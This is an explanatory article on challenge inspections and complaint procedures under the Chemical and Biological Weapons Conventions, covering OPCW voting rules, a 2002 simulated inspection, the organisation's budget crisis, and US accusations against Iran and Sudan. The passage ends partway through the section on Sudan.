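# Challenge inspections and complaint procedures in weapons treaties, and why states rarely or never use them

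## How a treaty lets one state accuse another

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection that one member state of a treaty demands in another. It can take place at any site, declared or not. A complaint procedure lets a state formally allege a breach of the treaty before an international body. Both exist because a state that breaks a weapons treaty will probably do so in secret, and a rival government may learn of it before any inspector does.

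The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, provides for challenge inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, lets states file complaints with the United Nations Security Council. No state is known to have requested a CWC challenge inspection. The only BWC complaint came from Russia in 2022, and the Security Council did not back it.

### What the two treaties ban

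The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. Many states also joined with reservations that, for chemical weapons, largely reduced the protocol to a promise not to use them first (Trapp, 2019, *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of chemical weapons as well as their use. It also obliges members to destroy their stocks and eliminate their old weapons factories under international inspection.

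Under the CWC, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine that a waterworks can legally hold becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb. An accusation may therefore have to address what a government intends to do with a chemical, as well as whether it has it.

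Nearly every state belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had 193 members in December 2025, according to *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Members finished destroying all declared stockpiles in 2023.

The BWC bans developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, along with the equipment to deliver them as weapons. It does not list use among the banned acts, which the Geneva Protocol covered. The BWC's ban also depends on purpose, which is harder to judge for germs and toxins because vaccine research and weapons research can involve the same microbe and much of the same equipment.

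The treaties differ most in who checks compliance. The CWC created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. All members sit in its Conference. An Executive Council of 41 members oversees compliance from day to day, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General employs the inspectors. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) puts their number at about 100. The BWC has no such organisation. A small support unit in Geneva helps members with meetings and paperwork, but it has no inspectors and no authority to investigate compliance. Talks on a protocol that would have added inspections collapsed in 2001.

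### Checks that run by themselves and checks that need an accuser

Most CWC verification needs no accusation. A new member has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons and weapons factories it has. Every member then reports each year on plants that make chemicals of concern, which the treaty sorts into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and their ordinary uses. Schedule 1 holds the worst, such as the nerve agent sarin, and Bertha gives the threshold for declaring their production as 100 grams a year. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, and a plant must be declared only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year. The OPCW then carries out routine inspections, which imply no suspicion of the state inspected. It chooses which declared sites to visit and when, and checks that the activity there matches the declaration.

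A state can evade this system by leaving a site out of its declaration. The system can also miss chemical weapons that are not on the schedules. Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, England, in 2018, always counted as chemical weapons under the purpose test. But they were not on any schedule until June 2020, so declarations and routine inspections did not cover them before then.

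Trapp and Tang (2021) point out in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* that the OPCW does not draw annual conclusions about each member's compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for the states whose nuclear material it monitors. Governments must therefore assess compliance themselves, using OPCW data and whatever their intelligence services can add, and then decide what to do with their assessments.

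Anything beyond routine checking needs a trigger, an act or event that starts a dormant procedure. A request from another member triggers a challenge inspection. The CWC has a related procedure, the investigation of alleged use, for when someone may already have used chemical weapons. A state that believes it is the victim can request one, and any other member can request one as a special form of challenge inspection.

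Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), verification can begin only after a member state makes a complaint. Members exchange annual reports on laboratories and disease outbreaks, but no international body checks these reports. Because there are no routine inspections, a government that suspects another member of running a secret weapons programme must either raise the matter itself or leave it unaddressed.

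### The steps, from a private question to the Security Council

A suspicious state can choose how hard to push. On the chemical side the main text is the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*. The BWC's rules, in its Articles V and VI, are far shorter. In rising order of severity, the steps are:

1. Private talks. Under the CWC, a member that receives a question about its compliance has ten days to reply with enough information to settle the doubt. Trapp and Tang find evidence that states do use this channel. BWC members also undertake to consult one another, though with no deadline.

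2. A clarification request through the OPCW's Executive Council. The same question now becomes a formal matter in front of 41 governments. The Council must forward it within 24 hours, and the questioned state again has ten days. If the answer does not satisfy the state that asked, it can demand a further one, and the Council may call on the Director-General to set up a group of experts to examine the available information. The BWC has no body that could play this part.

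3. A formal meeting. A CWC member that remains unsatisfied can request a special session of the Executive Council. If 60 days pass without a resolution, or if it thinks the matter urgent, it can request a special session of the whole Conference. The BWC counterpart is the formal consultative meeting, a meeting of all members to discuss one state's concern.

4. A challenge inspection under the CWC, or a complaint under the BWC. The inspected state cannot refuse a challenge inspection, and it may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. It can negotiate over what inspectors see, in order to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons (managed access). A BWC complaint goes to the Security Council, which may then decide to investigate.

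5. Referral to the Security Council. If an inspection finds a violation, the OPCW can demand that the state put it right, suspend some of its rights in the organisation and recommend collective measures to the other members. Cases of particular gravity go to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, which alone can impose binding sanctions or authorise force.

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can have inspectors establish the facts before any political body judges them. The Biological Weapons Convention combines these two steps, so a member must first take its allegation to the UN Security Council, a highly political body, and ask it to find the facts.

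Under Article IX, states should "whenever possible" try to talk first, but they may demand an inspection at once. The requesting state must set out the information behind its concern and must refrain from unfounded requests. After the inspection, the Executive Council considers whether the inspected state broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to demand an inspection. If there was abuse, the Council examines whether the requesting state should bear some of the cost.

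### Who can stop it

The Security Council has 15 members, and a resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour. Five members hold permanent seats: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any of these five can veto the resolution by voting against it, even if the other 14 members support it. A permanent member can use the veto to protect a friendly state as well as itself. Trapp and Tang recount that in November 2017 Russia vetoed a Japanese draft that would have extended the mandate of investigators of chemical attacks in Syria by one month, and the mandate expired that evening.

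No single state can veto a challenge inspection under the CWC. The treaty uses a red-light rule, under which a requested inspection goes ahead unless a set majority votes to stop it. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection by a vote of three quarters of all its members, and it may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, uses a green-light rule, under which a requested inspection goes ahead only if a set majority votes for it. In that treaty's executive council, 30 of the 51 members would have to approve.

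Suppose state A demands an inspection of state B, and both sit on the 41-member Executive Council. Neither may take part in the decision. Of the other 39 members, 25 vote to stop the inspection, 8 vote to allow it and 6 abstain.

| | Votes needed | Votes cast that way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-light rule (three quarters to stop) | 31 against | 25 against | The inspection goes ahead |
| Green-light rule (two thirds to approve) | 28 in favour | 8 in favour | No inspection |

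The two-thirds figure in the lower row is the Council's ordinary majority for matters of substance, used here for comparison. State A can win under the red-light rule if only nine of the 39 support it or abstain, whereas under the green-light rule it would have to persuade 28. The difference matters a great deal if most governments would rather stay out of a quarrel between two others, because abstentions help the accuser under the red-light rule but hurt it under the green-light rule.

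The rule that an inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it applies only to the inspection itself. Once the inspectors report, the Council returns to its ordinary majority, and state A would need 28 votes for the Council to decide that state B had violated the treaty. Under the BWC, the Security Council investigates a complaint only if it votes to, and any of its five permanent members can veto the investigation.

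### The record up to late 2026

In the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (7 July 2025), the Director-General wrote that no member had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use since the treaty took effect in 1997. No report of a request for either had appeared by early December 2026.

States have recently begun to use a milder step, the clarification request. Trapp and Tang wrote in 2021 that no state had ever requested formal clarification through the Executive Council. By July 2025 Mauritania, Chad and Benin had requested it from Sudan. On 5 March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom requested it from Russia, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). Russia responded on 13 March, within the ten-day limit, so at least part of the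 Article IX procedure works when a state invokes it. France followed up with a letter on 4 May, which the Council's chairperson circulated to members in the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

BWC members have held two formal consultative meetings, one at Cuba's request in 1997 and one at Russia's in 2022. Later that year Russia took its allegations against the United States to the Security Council, in the only complaint yet made under Article VI.

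States may have left the strongest procedures almost unused partly because most treaty members may well be honest. The threat of an inspection may help to keep them so, in which case a procedure can be effective even if no state invokes it. Honesty cannot be the complete explanation, however, because Syria cheated. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, notes that Bashar al-Assad's government went on using chemical weapons after it had joined the CWC in 2013 and after the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile.

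Another possible reason is that a challenge inspection begins with an explicit accusation. Trapp and Tang suspect that governments find this political threshold too high.

One possible reason states don't request challenge inspections is that other tools work better. The OPCW has sent missions to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom over the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals, all on an ad hoc basis rather than as challenge inspections.

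The individual cases should look different depending on which of these explanations hold. If nobody cheats, serious and well-supported accusations should be rare. If accusing another state would do the accuser too much harm, some governments should have had evidence, and perhaps even published it, without making the formal request. If other tools work better, they should have revealed the facts that a challenge inspection would have, including in countries whose governments did not want those facts found.

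## How a chemical weapons challenge inspection would run

### From "anytime, anywhere" to managed access

The United States made the most sweeping proposal for challenge inspections. In April 1984 Vice-President George H. W. Bush took a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and the inspections it proposed became known as "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union, which had long resisted foreign inspectors on its soil, rejected the idea at first but accepted the principle of mandatory challenge inspections in 1987. American officials then had to think harder about inspectors at their own secret sites. By 1991 the United States had retreated and wanted more time before inspectors entered a site and more control over what they saw there.

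From the late 1980s, British officials staged trial inspections at government sites, mainly to learn how a host could protect military and intelligence secrets while inspectors did their work. John Walker of the British Foreign Office later summarised the lessons for a workshop whose proceedings appear in Tucker (2002), *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The most important lesson for the treaty was that no building is too sensitive for some form of access, provided the hosts prepare it carefully. Another was that when hosts helped too much, inspectors grew suspicious and felt they were being led.

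In 1989 Britain also proposed a milder "ad hoc inspection". Any member could have sent inspectors to any site in another member state, without alleging a breach, to check whether anything there was banned or should have been declared. Developing countries turned it down, according to a chapter by Masahiko Asada, a law professor at Kyoto University, in Thakur and Haru (2006), *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. They thought it too close to a challenge inspection and did not want more inspectors at their factories. The treaty therefore has no inspection that a state can request without voicing a suspicion.

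The negotiations ended in 1992. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992), the committee's German chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, at first ran the talks on challenge inspections himself. In June he handed them to a British ambassador, with a Pakistani and a French ambassador as the main advocates. Twelve developing countries, including China, India and Iran, submitted their own paper on Article IX that month. Mexico's delegation later recalled that some governments had found it hard to accept even the smallest change to the text.

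Von Wagner defended the result as a balance between credible verification and national security. The treaty's rules on managed access incorporated the British finding.

### A rehearsal on paper

No real challenge inspection has taken place, so the most detailed picture of one comes from the workshop report that Tucker edited. In May 2002 the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, brought 28 experts from eight countries to Washington to talk through an invented case. Several governments had already held trial inspections, but with teams of only about ten inspectors, and the organisers wanted to know what would happen at a large, complicated site.

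In one scenario, the United States suspects the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon of making chemical weapons at an undeclared industrial complex of about 700 acres and 50 structures. The United States has suggestive but thin evidence. An American doctor passed on what a worker told her, two plant managers argued on an intercepted call about missing chemicals for a defence ministry order, and infrared images show unusual activity at night.

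The moderators had scripted Erehwon's behaviour, and seven of the eight countries represented were Western. The exercise therefore exposed practical problems well but was a much weaker guide to how an accused government would act.

### The request

The detailed rules are in the treaty's Verification Annex, in *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) publishes online. A request must name the state to be inspected, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the requesting state's observer. It must also identify the treaty provisions at issue, describe the suspected breach and supply "all appropriate information" on which the suspicion is based.

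The treaty sets no standard of proof for requesting a challenge inspection. Tucker's participants read it as requiring only a concern, which may fall far short of conclusive proof, and thought the requesting state could keep its sources secret. They also assumed that anything sent to the Executive Council would leak, since its members pass documents on to their governments, so they advised basing the request on press reports and other open material where possible. The inspectors still need precise information to know where to look, and the observer can give it to them in confidence.

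The requesting state can give the site's exact location after it files the request, as long as the inspected state receives the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour, checks that it is complete and helps the requesting state fix any gaps.

A request can cover any place under another member's "jurisdiction or control". The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* interprets this to include a state's ships and aircraft, its military bases abroad and any territory it occupies. Asada gives the example of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. If a member requested an inspection there, the United States would have to receive the inspectors and Cuba would have to help them. Inspecting a base in a country outside the treaty is harder because that country has no obligation to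 the inspectors. The inspected state must then take "all necessary measures" to get them in, but it does not break the treaty if it tries and fails.

### The Council's 12 hours

The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and the inspectors prepare during that time. Stopping it takes 31 votes, and this threshold is not lowered to account for the requesting and inspected states, which may not vote. Excluding either state from the vote therefore has the same effect as a vote to proceed.

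If the requesting and inspected states both sit on the Council, nine other members can keep the inspection from being blocked by voting for it, abstaining or staying away. Ten are needed if only one of the two states has a seat, and 11 if neither does. To block the inspection, opponents need the votes of about 79 per cent of eligible members when both states have seats and 76 per cent when neither does.

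The short deadline also favours the requesting state. In 2002 many Council representatives worked from Brussels rather than The Hague, and Tucker's participants doubted that all of them could assemble and get instructions from home in time. If 11 members miss the meeting, the rest cannot block the inspection. The participants thought a blocking vote extremely unlikely, and Asada concludes that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically.

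### From the airport to the site

In the table, hour 0 is when the first inspectors reach the point of entry. The treaty column assumes that the inspected state uses all the time the treaty allows.

| Hour | Latest point under the treaty | In the Erehwon scenario |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | The inspected state learns the location | Notice came 13 hours before arrival |
| 12 | It starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Its own officials did this until the team arrived |
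| 24 | It proposes another perimeter if it rejects the requested one | Hour 16 |
| 36 | The team reaches the site's perimeter | Hour 33 |
| 108 | The team gets access inside | Hour 108 |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it | Hour 192 |

Much of the delay comes from arguing about the inspection perimeter. The requesting state draws the first version, which must run at least ten metres outside any building. The inspected state can propose a different one, but it must enclose all of the original and should normally stay close to it. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the inspected state's version becomes final. Those 72 hours, plus the 36 allowed for getting there, make up the 108.

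Once at the perimeter, the inspectors can watch the exits, check departing vehicles within limits, and take air, soil and wipe samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the outside. In the hours before that, the inspected state records its own traffic. The workshop's participants put little faith in this self-monitoring and reported that the OPCW regarded it as "utterly lacking in credibility".

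Including the 12 hours' notice, the inspected state has about 120 hours to prepare. Asada quotes the arms control expert Michael Krepon, who thought this delay mattered less than it seems, because chemical weapons production is very hard to clean up and modern equipment could find traces in a reaction vessel even after thorough cleaning. If Krepon is right, a few days' delay harms an inspection less than being refused access, and the inspection depends on whether the team reaches the right vessel.

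Most of the waiting applies to undeclared sites. At a declared chemical plant, the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and the briefing and discussion of the inspection plan may take at most three more hours, so inspectors could be inside after about 27 hours. Even at an undeclared site, Part X requires access "as soon as possible", and within 108 hours at most. In 2002 the US Department of Defense nevertheless treated the full 108 hours as an absolute right, a reading Tucker's participants called controversial.

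Getting a team to the country would be difficult. The OPCW has no aircraft, and its planners found both buying and chartering them too expensive, so inspectors would normally travel on commercial flights. In the scenario, 30 inspectors and six tonnes of equipment had to reach a country served by two airlines, each with ten free seats a flight. Four inspectors went ahead, and the other 26 followed a day later on three flights. Erehwon kept the first four in the airport area, as the treaty allowed, until everyone had arrived and its officials had examined the equipment. The participants still favoured sending a small advance team, because a cooperative host could let it start watching the exits at once.

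Before entering the site, the team receives a briefing on its layout, hazards and normal work. A good briefing saves hours. Some of the worst briefings the participants knew of were given in exercises at American military sites, where the hosts tended to say as little as possible.

### Eighty-four hours inside

The 84 hours run day and night. Under the plan discussed at the workshop, each inspector would spend eight hours a day inspecting, eight on reports and support work, and eight resting. A team of 30 would have about ten people inspecting at any moment, and some of those would be guarding the gates.

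Inspectors could lose much of that time to language problems. The OPCW employed few interpreters with technical vocabulary, and adding outside linguists to a team required a long approval process. During a trial in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three quarters of what they heard. The participants did not want inspectors to depend on the host's interpreters and suggested that the OPCW hire translators to work remotely on documents and recordings.

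Chemical analysis is also slow. The portable laboratory takes four to six hours to unpack, calibrate and test. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site during an inspection. To be sure of results before leaving, the inspectors would have to collect the samples at least 48 hours before the end, which means in the first 36 hours, when they know the site least. They could send later samples to an outside laboratory or ask for more time.

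Software that hid part of each result to protect trade secrets made the samples even less useful. At its strictest setting, it showed only whether a Schedule 1 chemical was present, without naming it, so the chemist could not tell whether the machine was working properly. The participants preferred to run the full analysis while the host's representatives watched.

Most of the argument on site would be about managed access. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit what the team tests for and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway.

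Erehwon used one of these methods, random selection, at a research laboratory, where it let the team enter five of the 15 rooms, chosen by number. Some participants thought the team should have refused. Random selection suits a row of identical storage bunkers, where a few represent the rest, but laboratory rooms can serve quite different purposes. Several participants wanted the inspectors to walk through the whole building with the doors open before picking their five rooms.

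Workshop participants were generally unenthusiastic about managed access. They thought it protected the inspected state but did little for inspectors, who become more suspicious the more their access is managed. But the British trials had shown that without some such protection, inspections could expose secrets a government could not risk losing, and the treaty might then not have included a right to enter undeclared sites.

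### The observer and the press

The requesting state may send an observer, who can be its own citizen or a third country's. The observer can contact the requesting state's embassy throughout the inspection and make recommendations to the inspectors, who must keep the observer informed but need not follow the recommendations. The inspected state can refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal.

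Observers matter because they can vouch for the inspection at home, or denounce it. In one British trial, the organisers gave an energetic person playing the observer a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. Tucker's participants concluded that an inspected state should give the observer enough access to judge whether the inspectors had been thorough.

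The participants also expected many journalists at the first challenge inspection. In the scenario, someone leaks Erehwon's name, television crews hire boats to film the site from the river, and the government holds daily briefings to declare its innocence. The OPCW has issued only a short statement that does not name the country. They recommended adding a senior press adviser to the inspection team, because if the inspectors said nothing, the inspected state's account would be the only official one.

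### The reports and the review

The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection's end and can ask the OPCW to withhold confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report is due within 30 days and goes to every member. It must describe what the inspectors found and how much access and cooperation they received, so all members will learn of any obstruction.

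The Executive Council then reviews the case. Under *Article IX*, it must "address any concerns" about whether a breach occurred but need not reach a verdict. Asada traces this wording to the United States, which during the negotiations fought any suggestion that the Council or the Conference of all members could rule on whether a state had broken the treaty.

Erehwon's inspection ended without a clear answer. The inspectors had some access to every structure and found no Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals in the few samples they took. Tucker's participants thought many real inspections would end this way. A vague mandate could leave the team unsure what to look for, or the two sides could disagree about how much access would settle the matter. The participants also doubted that a guilty government would ever let inspectors find filled munitions, because refusing access would do it less political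 damage than discovery. They thought an inspection could realistically find a "whiff of cordite" at most.

For this reason they wanted the requesting state to explain from the start that it sought to clarify a concern, and that finding no proof would not clear the inspected state. This is sensible advice but may be hard to follow. A government that has just accused another of making chemical weapons will struggle to persuade the public that an inspection that found none was a success.

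### The penalty for abuse

A requesting state can face a charge of abuse at two points, when the Council decides whether to stop the inspection and when it reviews the final report. The workshop interpreted the rules as requiring a two-thirds majority, or 28 of 41 votes, to find abuse at the review. Article IX does not define "frivolous" or "abusive".

The only specific penalty is that the requesting state may have to pay some or all of the inspection's cost. The Council can also take other measures to redress the situation and make recommendations to the Conference, but Article IX lists no fines or automatic loss of rights.

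In the scenario, Erehwon's deputy foreign minister argues that an inspection which found nothing must have been frivolous and abusive. He demands compensation for his government's expenses and lost profits, plus punitive damages for the bad publicity. The treaty offers little basis for these claims. The Council considers separately whether a breach occurred and whether the request was abusive, so a request based on a well-founded suspicion need not count as abuse if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Article IX also does not mention punitive damages. For a large country, the possible bill looks like a minor deterrent compared with the embarrassment of a formal finding against it.

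### What American law allows

The treaty gives no state the right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Asada reports that section 307 of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the President deny an inspection of any facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security interests. Asada argues that passing this law did not break the treaty, but that using it to turn inspectors away would, because the American obligation is to admit them when they come.

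The US Constitution can also complicate an inspection. The Fourth Amendment protects people and companies from unreasonable searches, so American officials must obtain a criminal warrant for each owner of a private site who refuses access. Part X allows for this because, according to Asada, the United States insisted on it. The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches. It may not use this provision to conceal a violation, and if it gives less than full access, it must try to settle the concern by other means.

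The constitutional clause is easier to defend than Section 307. It applies to every member and limits how much inspectors see in a particular building, but the inspection still goes ahead. Section 307 would let one government cancel the whole inspection on its own judgement, which even 30 members of the Council cannot do under the red-light rule.

### Whether the OPCW could do it now

By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had held trial challenge inspections, some with OPCW staff taking part. The OPCW still reports to its members on its readiness, as it did in July 2025. Trials can teach inspectors the procedure, but because the hosts have agreed to them in advance, they cannot test how the OPCW would handle a government that does not want it there.

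A challenge inspection would now take a larger share of the OPCW's inspectors. The workshop assumed an inspectorate of 200, so a team of 30 would have taken 15 per cent of it. Bertha's more recent figure is about 100 inspectors, of whom the same team would take nearly a third, and routine inspections elsewhere would probably have to wait. Money was already short in 2002, when the OPCW's budget had no separate line for challenge inspections. Participants in Tucker's workshop suggested a contingency fund. They also insisted that cost should not decide whether a state requests an inspection, because the treaty obliges members to find the money.

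In 2026 members have not fully funded the OPCW's ordinary work. Koblentz wrote in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. That month the Russian news agency Prime, in *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), relayed a Washington Post report that the United States had paid only about 20 per cent of its dues for the year. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that by 23 November the OPCW was short about €21 million, a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because of the American arrears. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

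Under Part X, a state considering a challenge inspection can first ask the Director-General whether the OPCW can act on it immediately. A funding crisis makes it harder for her to say yes. If she concludes that the OPCW can no longer respond in time, she may ask the Executive Council to fix the problem, but the Council cannot make a member pay.

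## Iran and Sudan: American accusations without an inspection request

American officials have accused Iran of breaking the CWC for almost as long as the treaty has been in force, and in 2025 they accused Sudan too. The United States has imposed sanctions over both cases and criticised both governments at the OPCW, but it has never requested a challenge inspection in either country. The OPCW's current shortage of money cannot explain this in Iran's case, because the accusations began long before the shortage.

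The accusations come partly from a reporting requirement in American law. When the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it required the president to report to Congress every year on other members' compliance. Each report must have a classified and an unclassified version (U.S. State Department, 2024). American officials therefore have to assess compliance each year, even if they plan no action under the treaty.

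### Iran's disputed declaration

Iraq repeatedly attacked Iran with chemical weapons during their 1980–88 war. American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran started its own programme in 1983 and used chemical weapons from 1987, but a UN investigation into Iranian use was inconclusive. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), describes the later accusations in detail. The memo relies mainly on American and Israeli assessments, and FDD, a Washington think tank, favours further military strikes on Iranian chemical sites if intelligence supports them.

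In 1993 the US director of central intelligence estimated that Iran had made at least several hundred tons of chemical agents, and possibly 2,000 tons. Iran reportedly told the OPCW in 1998 that it had run only a limited programme and had abandoned it after the war. The United States has never accepted this, but its estimates have varied. In 1996 it put Iranian production at 1,000 tons a year. In 2006 it described a "small, covert" stockpile, and in 2007 it wrote that Iran was able to produce weapons when needed. In 2018 the State Department formally found Iran in breach of the treaty for the first time, and its charges again included an undeclared stockpile. Outsiders cannot tell how much the estimates varied because Iran's programme changed and how much because American knowledge of it did.

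Inspectors might have reduced that uncertainty. In January 2002 John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that challenge inspections might sometimes be the best way to resolve a concern about compliance. He called them "a flexible and indispensable tool" and rejected the idea that requesting one was an abuse of power.

Tucker quoted the speech that summer and pointed out that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran, which denied the charge, but had not requested an inspection. He expected any decision on whether to request one to depend on politics, the safety of intelligence sources and the fear of a retaliatory request. Cuba had already accused the United States of violating the treaty at Guantánamo Bay, which made the base a possible target for a retaliatory inspection.

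In November 2018 the American ambassador to the OPCW, Kenneth Ward, took the case to a meeting of the treaty's members. He said Iran had failed to declare a plant for filling aerial bombs and a transfer of chemical weapons to Libya in the 1980s, according to *US Ambassador*, a Reuters report in The Algemeiner. He also said the United States was concerned that Iran was developing chemicals for offensive use that act on the central nervous system.

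The Libyan charge has the best support because part of the evidence came from another government. Libya declared the weapons to the OPCW in 2011, and the United States assessed that they were Iranian-made. FDD adds that Iran did not respond when the OPCW asked about them. But a challenge inspection would have helped little, since the transfer took place decades ago and the dispute is mostly about records. Inspecting the alleged bomb-filling plant would have been much more useful, provided the United States knew where it was.

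### Anaesthetics as weapons

American and Israeli officials now concentrate on sedatives and anaesthetics that a weapon could spread as a fine spray. In 2002 Russian forces used a fentanyl derivative to end a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre, and about 130 civilians died. The State Department later noted that after the siege, Iranian academic papers had discussed the military potential of such drugs. It also reported that in 2014 the chemistry department of the military-controlled Imam Hossein University tried to buy kilograms of the sedative medetomidine from Chinese exporters.

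In 2023 an unknown group of hackers published documents from the university. The American ambassador at the time, Laura Gross, told the Executive Council in March 2024 that the documents explained in detail how to turn medetomidine into a weapon. Her successor, Shampaine (2025), also cited leaked Iranian documents in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Nicole Shampaine* and called on Iran to verifiably destroy its programme.

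These drugs have ordinary medical uses, so finding medetomidine in a laboratory would prove little. Inspectors would need to find grenades designed to spread it, test records, or quantities too large for medical use. The hacked documents reportedly describe tests of drugs in grenades, so they are a more useful guide for inspectors than the attempted purchase alone.

In June 2025 Israel bombed a research complex belonging to the Shahid Meisami Group, which the United States had sanctioned in 2020 for testing and producing incapacitating chemicals. Iran called a special meeting of the Executive Council about the attack. Israel's deputy ambassador to the Netherlands, Yaron Wax, alleged at the meeting that Iran now appeared to have produced fentanyl-based munitions. He said the strike had destroyed laboratories and production halls.

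The OPCW could not confirm what had been in the building that Israel bombed. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025), Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's head, said the facility was undeclared, so his staff had no mandate to verify it. Right beside it stood a declared site, which the OPCW could monitor, and an Iranian laboratory that the OPCW had approved for its own network. To enter the bombed building, inspectors needed an invitation from Iran or a request from another member. On 26 June Arias asked Iran about damage to the declared site and laboratory and any release of toxic chemicals. Iran had not replied by 8 July.

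Israel had no right to request an inspection because it has signed the CWC but never ratified it. According to FDD, Israel has not ratified partly because it fears that another member could demand a challenge inspection at its nuclear facilities. The United States had the right to request an inspection, and it had publicly named the group five years before the strike.

### How much of the Iranian case is public

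The public evidence includes scientific papers, the attempted purchase, the hacked documents, the munitions that Libya declared and products that the Shahid Meisami Group advertised at defence exhibitions. Some of the papers describe making tiny amounts of Novichok nerve agents, work that the Iranian scientists presented as a contribution to detection. The governments have not released samples from a suspected Iranian weapons site, and no OPCW report confirms a current stockpile. The public evidence gives fairly strong support to the claim that Iranian scientists studied sedatives as weapons, weaker support to the claim that Iran manufactured such weapons, and weaker still to the claim that it keeps a stockpile. FDD itself cites the intelligence failures before the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a reason for caution.

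There is also no public record of a formal clarification request to Iran, and the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) mentions none. A request would have obliged Iran to answer, without the cost or publicity of an inspection.

In January 2026 Iran's government violently suppressed protests, and several groups alleged that its forces had used poisonous chemicals. In response, FDD proposed publicising more American intelligence, suspending Iran's rights at the OPCW and, if necessary, bombing chemical facilities. It did not recommend a challenge inspection, and it expected Iran to refuse access to any OPCW investigation of the protests. But refusing a challenge inspection would itself break the treaty, which would give the United States a simpler case for suspension than its disputed intelligence does.

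### Sudan: the finding and the first replies

Sudan's army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been at war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. On 16 January 2025 the United States sanctioned Burhan and alleged that his army had used chemical weapons. The United States published no evidence, as Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* noted.

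On 24 April, the United States formally found, under a 1991 American law on chemical and biological weapons, that Sudan had used chemical weapons. The State Department's spokesperson announced the finding on 22 May in *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons* (Bruce, 2025) and said the government had sent Congress the finding and an addendum to its annual compliance report. Sanctions took effect in late June, including limits on exports to Sudan and on Sudan's access to American government credit.

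Sudan denied the charge the next day and objected to the procedure. In a statement that its UN ambassador sent to the Security Council (Mohamed, 2025, *Letter dated 24 May 2025 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*), the foreign ministry complained that the United States had bypassed the OPCW, where Sudan held a seat on the Executive Council. The objection was convenient for an accused government, but the United States had in fact told Congress that Sudan was violating the treaty without starting any of the treaty's procedures for finding out.

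Three African states then did so. Mauritania sent the first request, a diplomatic note dated 4 June (*مذكرة شفهية*, 2025), asking Sudan whether anyone had used chemical weapons in the war and whether Sudan had such weapons or knew of any on its territory. Sudan had just set up a national committee to investigate, and its foreign ministry said it did not believe the allegations. Mauritania asked how such a committee could be impartial, when it would report and whether independent investigators would take part. Chad and Benin sent requests later that month, and Guinea-Bissau wrote in support.

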